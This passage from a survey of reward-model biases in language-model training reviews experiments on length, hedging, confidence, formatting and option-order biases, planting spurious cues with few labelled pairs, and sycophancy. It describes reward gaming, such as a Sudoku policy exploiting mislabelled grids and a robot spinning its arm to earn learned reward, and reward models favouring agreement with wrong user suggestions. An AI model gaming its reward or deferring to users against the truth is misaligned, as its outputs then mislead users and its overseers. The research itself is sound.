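DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards longer answers. It couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually scored the correct solution higher when that solution was much longer. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, and conclude that the developers overcorrected.

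This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training data. People might also dislike a simple calculation spread over 477 words, so a penalty for padding could match their preferences. The penalty is still harmful when it makes a model favour a wrong answer over a correct one. The padding may also have introduced mistakes, which would justify some of the lower scores.

On RewardBench 2, scores from the four newer models still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. A model that penalises padding in mathematics can still score longer answers higher overall, because longer answers are often more complete and some prompts call for more length. When Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. This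 smaller figure is more relevant to what users see, because best-of-N chooses among answers to a single prompt.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models could recognise some of the correct padded solutions. Fein and colleagues subtracted the average internal state for concise solutions from the average for padded ones. They then removed the resulting direction from each answer's internal state before the model computed its score. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. Its internal state must have contained information about correctness that its sensitivity to length had been masking, so noise in its estimate of quality doesn't fully explain its errors on padded solutions here.

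### Hedging and stated confidence

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put a phrase before the answer saying that the writer wasn't entirely sure. When the correct answer had this phrase and the wrong one didn't, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. The models also usually scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, but on one set of questions the AllenAI model scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

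The effect on accuracy is more informative than the win count for identical answers, because even a tiny penalty for hedging could change that count but would rarely push a correct answer below a wrong one. A loss of more than 20 points means the penalty often outweighed whatever advantage the model gave correct answers.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence as a number. They added a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence, along with an instruction explaining the scale. ArmoRM and a second model, used as an implicit reward model, consistently favoured the version with the higher score, whether the benchmark marked the answer as chosen or rejected.

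Leng and colleagues note that reward-model training sets generally contain neither answers with explicit confidence scores nor prompts that request them, so the models can't simply have copied raters' choices between high and low scores. They may have learned from labels to prefer a confident tone and extended that preference to numerical scores, or their backbones may already have linked high ratings with good text. Nobody asked human raters to judge these pairs, so it is unknown whether people would share the models' preference.

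Leng and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's preference affects the policy. They continued training a reward model so that high confidence raised the scores of chosen answers and lowered those of rejected ones. They trained two policies on the same prompts, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected one. With a Llama 3 policy that answered directly, the correction reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on all six sets of test questions. On TruthfulQA, the gap was 0.46 before reinforcement learning, 0.55 after training with the original reward model and 0.40 after training with the corrected one. Since the reward model was the main difference between the two policies, this is good evidence that the original reward model's preference for high stated confidence contributed to overconfidence in the policies.

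Fein and colleagues repeated the scoring test with the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high", and measured how well each model's preferred label predicted whether it had picked the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for DeBERTa. The newer models' preferences are therefore still a poor guide to when confidence is justified, although they don't all reward high confidence regardless of whether the answer is right.

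### Agreement, familiar style and the order of options

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model had answered correctly and then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. The last two columns of the table show that these rates have different explanations. The AllenAI model almost always chose the right answer when the user suggested it, so its 58% agreement with wrong suggestions probably reflects deference to the user. DeBERTa chose the right answer only 60% of the time even when the user suggested it, so adding any suggestion seems to have disrupted its judgment.

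A user's suggestion can also be useful evidence when a model is unsure. Fein and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by using only questions the model had got right, but a model may get a question right by a narrow margin. When they removed a direction associated with agreement from the AllenAI model's internal state, its agreement with wrong suggestions on mathematics questions rose from 76% to 89%. On questions it had originally got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%. The model apparently had no simple, separate signal for sycophancy that the researchers could remove without damaging its use of good suggestions.

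The reward models also responded to the writing styles of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable the text was under one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated the result with the reward score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Some of these correlations may reflect quality, since a language model that typically writes better text should earn higher scores.

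A bias based on the order of options is harder to trace to what people want. Fein and colleagues listed four possible answers in the user's question and moved the correct one from first place to last, without changing the response that the reward model scored. On mathematics problems, this changed the accuracy of the Llama-based Skywork model by 24 points and that of the AllenAI model by 18. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, it made no difference to the Skywork model's accuracy and changed the AllenAI model's by 7 points. A rater has no reason to prefer a correct answer because the user listed it first. Ordinary language models also favour options in certain positions, so the backbones may have had the bias before they were trained on any preference labels.

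## Experiments that change the labels and retrain the model

Changing a reward model's labels and retraining it can show which of its biases came from the labels. Comparing a finished model with human judgments can't show this. Suppose researchers change the labels so that they no longer favour long answers, and keep everything else the same. If the retrained model no longer prefers long answers, the labels were necessary for that preference. If it still prefers them, something else contributes, such as the backbone or the fitting.

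Researchers seldom change only the labels. Deleting pairs also shrinks the data set and alters its mix of prompts. Adding pairs that penalise a cue, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, can suppress a bias whether it came from the raters or from reward learning. Removing a cue's correlation with the labels stops the model from either copying or amplifying a bias in them, so it can show that the labels matter but not how closely the model followed them.

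### Balancing three data sets by length

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models with a 7-billion-parameter Llama backbone on WebGPT, the Stack Exchange answers and RLCD. RLCD involved no raters. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, one of them after a prompt that asked it, for example, to be unhelpful. That answer counted as rejected.

The researchers then balanced each data set. They grouped pairs by length difference, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one in every group. To measure length bias, they had a language model write eight answers to each prompt and correlated length with reward within each set of eight.

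| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Paid raters | Upvotes | Prompts to a language model |
| Number of pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Labels matched by always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
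| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, the correlation disappeared when the imbalance was removed. The backbone and the training method stayed the same, so neither was enough to produce the bias without the imbalance. But only WebGPT has labels from paid raters, so the evidence about paid raters comes from a single data set of fewer than 20,000 pairs.

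Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness labels. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, perhaps because short refusals are usually harmless. The prompts and answers changed along with the labels, but the result makes it unlikely that the backbone leads reward models to favor longer answers regardless of the labels.

RLCD is the exception, since balancing barely reduced the correlation between length and reward. The model's preference for length may come from something other than the balance of the labels. But the researchers measured the correlation on ordinary answers, not on counterfactual pairs, and a model that rewards useful detail would also tend to score longer answers higher. After balancing, the RLCD model was still 10 points more accurate than the length rule, so it had evidently learned more than length.

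The balanced WebGPT model was barely better than guessing. Balancing discarded at least 11% of the WebGPT pairs, because the longer answer had won 55.7% of them and the shorter one at most 44.3%. (The minimum is 19% for Stack Exchange and 26% for RLCD.) Having less WebGPT data is unlikely to explain why the model lost most of its advantage over chance, unless balancing discarded far more than the minimum. More likely, the original model had learned little from WebGPT besides length. The test labels also still favoured longer answers, so a model that ignored length would have scored lower even if it judged quality equally well. Lamparth and colleagues cite later work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

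### How balancing can tilt the labels

Balancing can penalise length even when no rater did, as can subtracting an estimated length effect from the scores. The raters in the earlier example care only about completeness but choose the longer answer 58% of the time. To balance 100 of their pairs, a developer has to discard 16 of the 58 in which the longer answer won.

| | Longer answer wins | Shorter answer wins | Win rate of the more complete answer |
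|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer more complete, before | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Longer answer more complete, after | 39 | 6 | 87% |
| Shorter answer more complete, before | 4 | 36 | 90% |
| Shorter answer more complete, after | 3 | 36 | 93% |

The label tilt for length was zero before balancing. Balancing changed it to ln(42/58), or −0.32, so an ideal reward model would learn to penalise length. The negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack Exchange could reflect this, though they are close to zero.

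Balancing reduces the tilt toward longer answers to about zero only if the whole association between length and preference came from raters actually preferring longer answers. Singhal and colleagues' experiment therefore traces the cause to the labelled pairs, but it can't separate what the raters wanted from which answers they were shown.

### Confident predictions and the size of the gap

To find out why length had so much influence, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes through the data and recorded the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. For most pairs, the average difference was close to zero. When it was large, the higher-scoring answer was usually the longer one, whether or not raters had chosen it. The researchers suggest that a small number of easy pairs, in which raters chose the longer answer, may dominate training.

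A model that had learned only the raters' length preference, without exaggerating it, would produce the same pattern. It would score answers by length alone, so it would agree with the raters whenever they preferred the longer answer and disagree whenever they preferred the shorter one. The finding is good evidence that the models had learned little besides the length preference, but it doesn't show that they exaggerated it.

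Singhal and colleagues tested the easy-pairs explanation by training only on pairs with low confidence, about half the data. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Easy pairs are therefore not the main reason for the bias in WebGPT, the one data set that paid raters labelled.

Adding a different kind of pair worked better. The researchers enlarged each data set by 25% with pairs that labelled an answer to the prompt, even one that raters had rejected, as better than an answer to an unrelated prompt. The correlation fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack Exchange and 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. The original labels were unchanged, so the models' reliance on length also depended on the other pairs in the training data. However, the rejected answers in the new pairs had been chosen for their own prompts, and chosen answers tend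 to be longer, so the new pairs may have slightly favoured short answers.

A correlation of 0.72 doesn't measure amplification, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap. A model that gave length a tiny weight and everything else none would have a correlation of 1. The paper's results for the policy come closer to measuring it. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens and raised the average reward by 0.82 points. Only 2% of that increase remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is 0.82 higher is chosen 69% of the time, whereas raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time in the labels. That would suggest amplification if the labelled pairs had also differed by about 130 tokens, but the differences were probably smaller, since WebGPT answers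 averaged 169 tokens.

Policies trained to produce longer answers did almost as well as policies trained on learned rewards. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators built from OpenAI's models preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. The annotators' possible preference for length can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text but won only 48% of the time.

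Changing the labels also shortened the policy's answers. The policy trained with the balanced Stack Exchange reward model wrote answers that averaged 148 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time. Answers from the policy trained with the original reward model averaged 257 tokens.

### Reversing labels without removing pairs

Reversing a label is a cleaner intervention than deleting a pair because it keeps the prompt, the answers and the number of pairs the same. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately reversed some labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, including 6.56% of the labels in the data set on length. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training pair affects a model's errors, to find harmful labels and reverse them.

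The retrained models were up to 14% more accurate on a test set where the more concise answer was better, and up to 16% more accurate on one where the less sycophantic answer was better. They did slightly worse on the sets where the longer or more sycophantic answer was better. Changing the labels while keeping the same answers therefore changed both biases. The researchers suspect that the method corrected some biased labels already in the original data as well as the ones they had added.

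### How few pairs it takes to plant a bias

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how a reward model responds to different amounts of training data that favours formatting. They began with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a data set labelled by GPT-4, and deleted all examples containing bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which a formatted answer beat the same answer with the formatting removed. After each round of training, they tested the model on 200 new pairs of this kind, counting ties as half a win.

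| Share of planted pairs | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, the doses range from about 100 to about 1,000 pairs. The margin of error is up to 7 percentage points, so the small increases for bold at the two lowest doses could be chance, but the jump for lists at the lowest dose is too large to be chance.

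The labels in this experiment favored formatting as strongly as possible. Zhang and colleagues had removed all other examples of formatting, so the formatted answer won every comparison that could teach the model about it. Matching those labels exactly would take an infinite reward gap, and a model that did so would score the formatted version higher in all 200 test pairs. The models' preference was weaker than that, so they reduced the bias in the labels, although learning a bias from less than 1% of the data looks like extreme amplification.

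The same addition would matter much less in data that already contained the cue. If 10,000 pairs differed in formatting and the formatted answer won half of them, adding 500 pairs that it always won would raise its win rate to only 52.4%, a log-odds of 0.10. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a simple cue from very few consistent examples, but not what happens when raters lean slightly towards formatting across thousands of pairs.

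Without any planted pairs, the preference for bold was still 57.5%. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a significant remaining bias, which would point to an origin outside the labels, but the evidence is thin because the result is barely outside the margin of error. In a separate experiment, they trained one model on the unfiltered pairs and another on only the pairs without bold text or lists. The preference for bold fell from 89.0% to 49.0%, and the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 52.5%. Almost all of the formatting bias therefore depended on the labelled pairs. The filtering removed 57% of the data, and the model's RewardBench scores fell.

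Planted cues can also affect the policy's answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes experiments in which a biased reward model made a cue more common in a policy's answers, even when only 5% of the preference data linked the cue with quality. The policies did not link the cue with quality at the start. When the researchers used a more trustworthy reward model to select the policies' answers, the cue became slightly less common.

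### Planted errors and correct labels

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, planted label errors in a task where the correct labels can be checked. They trained a classifier on a million examples to tell valid Sudoku grids from invalid ones. They labeled 500 of the invalid grids "valid", and these were the only grids that ended in the digit 7.

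The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data from the same source, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. The researchers then used it as the reward for a model that completes partly filled grids. Soon about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time.

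Here, too, the labels were all consistent about the cue. The errors made up only 0.05% of the data, but they were the only evidence about grids ending in 7, so the classifier learned its labels correctly and the policy amplified the errors. For a reward model trained on human labels, the comparable risk is a rare kind of answer that raters consistently misjudge.

In a second Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues kept every label correct but chose the invalid grids so that 99.9% of them repeated a digit among the last nine. The classifier again did almost perfectly on test data. Early in training, the policy mostly produced grids without such repeats, and these received an average reward above 0.98 although 93% of them were invalid. The choice of examples had let the classifier judge validity by whether the last nine digits contained a repeat.

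The same thing happened with human annotations. Experts had marked the errors in machine translations from Chinese to English, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") lay outside the marked errors. Nothing suggests that the experts liked ellipses. After reinforcement learning with a reward fitted to their annotations, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. In another run, the policy instead filled its translations with the word "conduct". One would expect the cue to change between runs if the reward model had fitted chance patterns in its sample.

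Correct labels can fit more than one rule. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the training data, four of the foods always came from the same category, such as fruit. "Choose the item that differs from the others" and "choose the item that isn't a fruit" fit those labels equally well. The model often did no better than chance on other categories, so it had probably learned the rule specific to the training category.

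### Synthetic raters with a known preference

When a program generates the preference labels, researchers know exactly which criteria determine them and can check whether the reward model has learned any others. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, did this with simulated robots. They used a known reward function to label pairs of robot movements and trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the known reward function.

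| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on test pairs | Success with the true reward | Success with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, so the label tilt for speed was zero. But in the training data, good positions were correlated with slightly higher speeds, and the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. The policy learned to spin the arm very fast, which earned far more of the learned reward than reaching the target. In the feeding task, the robot learned to move its spoon behind the patient's head, because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples and the learned reward kept rising past the mouth.

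These are introduced biases, and the experiment rules out several of the usual explanations. There were no human raters who could have preferred the cue or taken shortcuts. The network started from random values, so it could not have inherited a bias from a backbone. High accuracy on new test pairs also counts against overfitting in the strict sense. The remaining explanation is that the fitting procedure used a correlation in the examples.

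Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy, while adding errors to the labels made policies worse even when test accuracy stayed high. The main limitation is that a small network that takes joint angles as input is very different from a language model trained on millions of documents. A good language model backbone might predict quality well enough to make irrelevant cues unnecessary.

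Researchers have since moved closer to language models. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The change in the probability the policy gives an answer acts as an implicit reward. They identify two ways the policy can come to rely on an irrelevant cue. The chosen answers may contain more of the cue on average, or the cue may be correlated with qualities that determine the choice. Adding more data from the same source does not remove either problem.

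This appears to conflict with the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues describe, in which the learned reward matches the raters' preferences exactly. If labels followed a Bradley-Terry model based on the relevant qualities, and the policy could represent those qualities fully, an ideal fit would give an irrelevant cue no weight. Reliance on the cue must therefore come from a departure from that case, such as a part of quality that the model can't observe.

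Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model that recommends one of two hotels. The synthetic rater chose based on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term for each hotel. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, didn't affect its choices but tended to be higher for better hotels. If the random term wasn't visible in the hotel profiles, those fields could help the model predict it, as in the noisy-reading mechanism.

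To change what the labels taught, the researchers added ties to the training data. Each tie was a pair of hotels that differed only in the seven irrelevant fields, with the winner picked at random. They then tested the retrained model on data where those fields were higher for worse hotels. It chose the better hotel 74.6% of the time after training with 500 randomly selected ties, and 92.1% of the time with the 500 ties on which the original model's implicit rewards had differed most. The original model must have been treating the irrelevant fields as signs of quality, because the hotels in those ties differed in nothing else. In a similar test, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis in the training data and fewer in the test data. Accuracy was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with selected ones.

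A synthetic rater with a tilt of zero can reveal an introduced bias, but measuring amplification requires a rater who favours the cue, ideally by several amounts. Researchers could then plot the reward gap against the tilt. If the reward model copies the rater's preference, the plot would be a straight line through zero with a slope of one. A steeper line would mean that training multiplies the preference. In the earlier noisy-reading example, the line has a slope of one, but the reward gap is already 0.21 at a tilt of zero. The gap would therefore be about three times the tilt when the tilt is 0.1, but only 21% larger than the tilt when the tilt is 1.0, although the mechanism is the same.

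*ABC-Align* (2026) has the adjustable rater that such a test needs. Its synthetic teacher scores items on 20 features, and the researchers shift the teacher's weights away from the true ones by a chosen amount. But the biased teacher adds no random noise to its choices, so apparently only the relative weights of the features can be recovered from its labels. Comparing a tilt and a reward gap in log-odds would require the teacher to choose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that a slight preference for a cue produced a slight majority of labels favoring it.

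## What the pretrained model contributes

Researchers can also keep the labels fixed and change the backbone, the pretrained language model they build the reward model from. If two reward models learn from the same labels but end up with different reward gaps for a cue, at most one of them can be accurately reproducing the raters' preference for that cue.

### How a backbone can favour an answer

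The layer that turns the backbone's internal state into a score is usually linear, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes. If h is the list of numbers that make up that state, then the score, leaving out a constant, is

$$r = w \cdot h.$$

Preference training sets the scoring layer's weights w and usually adjusts the backbone as well. But the backbone first learned its representation h by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, where tone, layout and opinions all help with prediction. If adding a cue to an answer changes h by d, the reward gap for that cue is w·d, so the gap depends on the backbone as well as the preference labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, gives a similar account, in which the backbone's representation limits what the scoring layer can extract and the comparisons determine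 which direction that layer rewards.

A pretrained backbone can make a cue easier to learn. Suppose raters slightly prefer confident answers, and developers train only the scoring layer, which turns the backbone's output h into a reward. If confidence changes h four times as much in one backbone as in another, the reward gap between confident and unconfident answers at first grows 16 times as fast, because the scoring weights change four times as fast and each weight has four times the effect on the gap. With enough training, both models could match the raters' preference, but if training stops early, their gaps will differ.

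The pretrained model can also lead a reward model to score some answers higher than others when no label compares them. This preference appears only once training begins, because a new scoring layer's initial scores are arbitrary. Suppose the reward model learns from the labels to give accuracy a weight of 2, and no labeled pair differs in confidence. If the pretrained model's representations of confident and accurate text have an overlap of 0.3, a confident answer scores 0.6 higher than an otherwise identical answer that lacks confidence. That gap corresponds to raters choosing the confident answer 65% of the time, although no rater has expressed such a preference. If the representations did not overlap, the gap would be zero.

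Collecting more labels of the same kind may not remove a leaning inherited from the pretrained model, because many reward functions can explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size, as Lamparth and colleagues note. If nothing in the labels is linked to a cue, the model can't easily learn a bias toward that cue from them, but an inherited leaning would remain. An inherited leaning can also start out large and shrink as training on the labels corrects it.

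### Llama and Gemma reward models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten highly ranked public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the prompts asked about the best thing and half about the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Some concerned *agency*, meaning individual goals (freedom, success), and others *communion*, meaning relationships (love, family). The researchers then ranked the words by score within each model.

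When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a rank drawn at random from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words at the top of their rankings. The ten highest-scoring answers included on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama, and five communion words and no agency words for Gemma.

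These ten models also differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same contrast in the language models themselves. They found it in the probabilities that a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma assigned to the words, both before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The result before tuning matters because developers often build reward models on instruction-tuned models, which may already have learned from earlier preference labels. A contrast found only after tuning could have come from the raters who provided those labels.

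The researchers then trained their own reward models on the two instruction-tuned backbones, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork data, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama model for words such as "families". But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before the models had seen every pair once, and it never closed.

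This pattern fits a bias inherited from pretraining better than ease of learning. If ease of learning caused the gap, the gap should start at zero and grow during training. The evidence on timing is incomplete because the first checkpoint came after the models had trained on 16,000 comparisons (1,000 steps of 16 pairs each).

Larger samples of a different data set reduced the gap further. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, which is more than PRISM or WebGPT contains. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion more strongly than Gemma, and even 100,000 pairs didn't close its gap with either Llama or Gemma. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves the backbone's ability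 to generate text.

The experiments used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole backbone. Full training might erase more of the leaning. It is also unclear which reward model was closer to what people want, because nobody compared the scores with raters' choices between the same words. The Skywork labels are weak evidence of human preferences, since most came from ArmoRM, which is built on Llama.

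### Backbones that differ only by chance

Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and training text, among other things. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared models with almost none of these differences. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model on the same collection of web text. The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each version saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times per task, again changing only the seed, to produce 25 reward models for each task and size.

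For Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the reward models' accuracy on ordinary test pairs varied little, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run also gave high scores to the answer one of them picked as best, while models from other runs scored it considerably lower. The disagreement persisted at the largest model size and grew when a policy was trained against one of the reward models.

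A random seed contains no values, so these differences show how the backbone affects scores that the labels don't determine. The differences also affect how well an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores are combined, can correct its members' errors. As with raters under a common strain, averaging helps less when errors are more correlated. For five models with equally large errors, averaging reduces the error variance by 48% if the correlation between any two is 0.4, but by only 16% if it is 0.8. Models that share a backbone should therefore gain less from averaging, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-N. Against the starting policy, the summaries won 85.3% of comparisons when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five. The judge was a larger reward model trained on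 the same labels, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. When a separate language model judged the outputs, the five-run ensemble again did better on summaries, but the ensembles did not differ significantly on helpfulness.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that save computing by attaching several scoring layers to one backbone. Because all the members share that backbone, they should all inherit its errors.

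Averaging the reward models in an ensemble can't remove an error they all share. In the summary data, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but reinforcement learning against the five-run ensemble doubled the length of the policy's summaries. Training against any single member also lengthened them substantially. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the policy's answers did so with the ensemble and with three of its five members, so the pretraining seed may affect lists more than length.

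The reward models could have produced these changes without amplifying the raters' preferences. If a policy starts with lists in 8% of its answers, reaching 50% requires a change of 2.44 in log-odds. At an optimisation strength of 10, that takes a reward gap of only 0.24, which corresponds to raters choosing the list 56% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues measured the policies' answers but not the reward gaps. An error that appears with all five seeds could still come from the labels, or from the text and architecture that the backbones shared.

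### Sycophancy before preference training

Language models can be sycophantic before they learn from any preference labels. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A 2023 study of Google's PaLM also found sycophancy in the larger pretrained models, but a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or none.

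Yao and colleagues explain part of the conflict by separating two behaviours. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the claim moved the log-odds of the answers. Every pretrained model moved towards the claim, and moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. However, merely mentioning an option had 50–100% of the effect of the professor's claim, so much of this movement isn't deference.

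The other behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering a reason. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while all the later versions gave them up more often. But preference training wasn't always the cause. In the Tülu 3 models, the behaviour was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and preference training then reduced it.

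Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that even this second behaviour usually appears before post-training. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, writing the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves and then having the user disagree. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points once the developers had added instruction-style text to the pretraining data. Models may abandon a verdict written for them more readily than their own answer, which could explain some of the difference from Yao and colleagues' results.

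Huang and Cai also found that pretraining is a poor predictor of which questions will make the finished model give in. That pattern mostly forms during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so two models with the same pretrained base can be about equally sycophantic but on different questions.

Both studies show that a model's tendency to agree doesn't have to come from preference raters. But they tested models that write answers, not reward models that score them, and a reward model built on a backbone that tends to write agreeable answers won't necessarily score those answers highly.

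### Does this extend to length and confidence?

Inherited preferences should be easier to find among values such as freedom and love, because few training pairs require a reward model to choose between them. Almost every pair differs in length, so the labels have many chances to override a length preference inherited from the pretrained model. The retraining experiments already suggest this. Changing the training pairs removed most of the length preference on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, and most of the formatting preference in Zhang and colleagues' tests, whereas an inherited preference strong enough to survive training should have remained.

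The pretrained model can still affect how a reward model responds to text. *RewardBench 2* (2025), for example, reports that reward models slightly favor text from the pretrained model they were built on, even after accounting for their training data.

Fein and colleagues varied the backbone and measured biases related to length, confidence and agreement. The three Skywork-V2 models they tested share a training pipeline but have different backbones. They also tested a model from the Allen Institute for AI that has the same Llama 3.1 8B backbone as one of the three but was trained differently. This allows a rough comparison among models of similar size.

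| Measure | Llama 8B, AllenAI training | Llama 8B, Skywork training | Qwen 8B, Skywork training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is padded | 25.0 points | 7.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 22.6 points | 27.1 points | 23.1 points |
| Agreement with a wrong suggestion | 58.3% | 30.8% | 23.7% |
| Correlation between preferred confidence label and correctness | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

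Changing the training affected padding and agreement much more than changing the backbone did. The two changes affected hedging about equally, and the backbone mattered more only for stated confidence. That fits the argument about coverage, since preference data rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, which gives the backbone more influence over stated confidence.

The comparison is only suggestive, because it includes one trained model for each combination, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results show how much chance differences between backbones can matter. Size also matters, since the smallest Skywork model, built on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen backbone, agreed with wrong suggestions almost twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A weaker backbone may judge correctness less well and so give more weight to a user's suggestion, without having inherited any preference for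 agreement.

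## Labels from AI models compared with labels from people

A language model can supply the labels as well as serve as the backbone. A developer can show a finished chatbot the two bread answers, ask which is better and record the reply as a preference label. Researchers call training on such labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

A reward model trained on a chatbot's labels has no human raters of its own. If it favours long answers, it may still have inherited a preference that people expressed years earlier, because the chatbot has usually been through preference training itself. The bias could also come from the chatbot's pretraining or from the developer's instructions to it.

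Whether a reward model has copied a bias therefore depends on whether it is compared with the labelling model or with people. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and the labelling model chooses it 80% of the time. A reward model that scores the agreeable answer 1.39 higher has copied its labels exactly, but it has a bias that people's choices don't show. Lamparth and colleagues similarly note that, in audits, estimates of how much a reward model relies on a cue depend on whether people or a language model labelled the test data.

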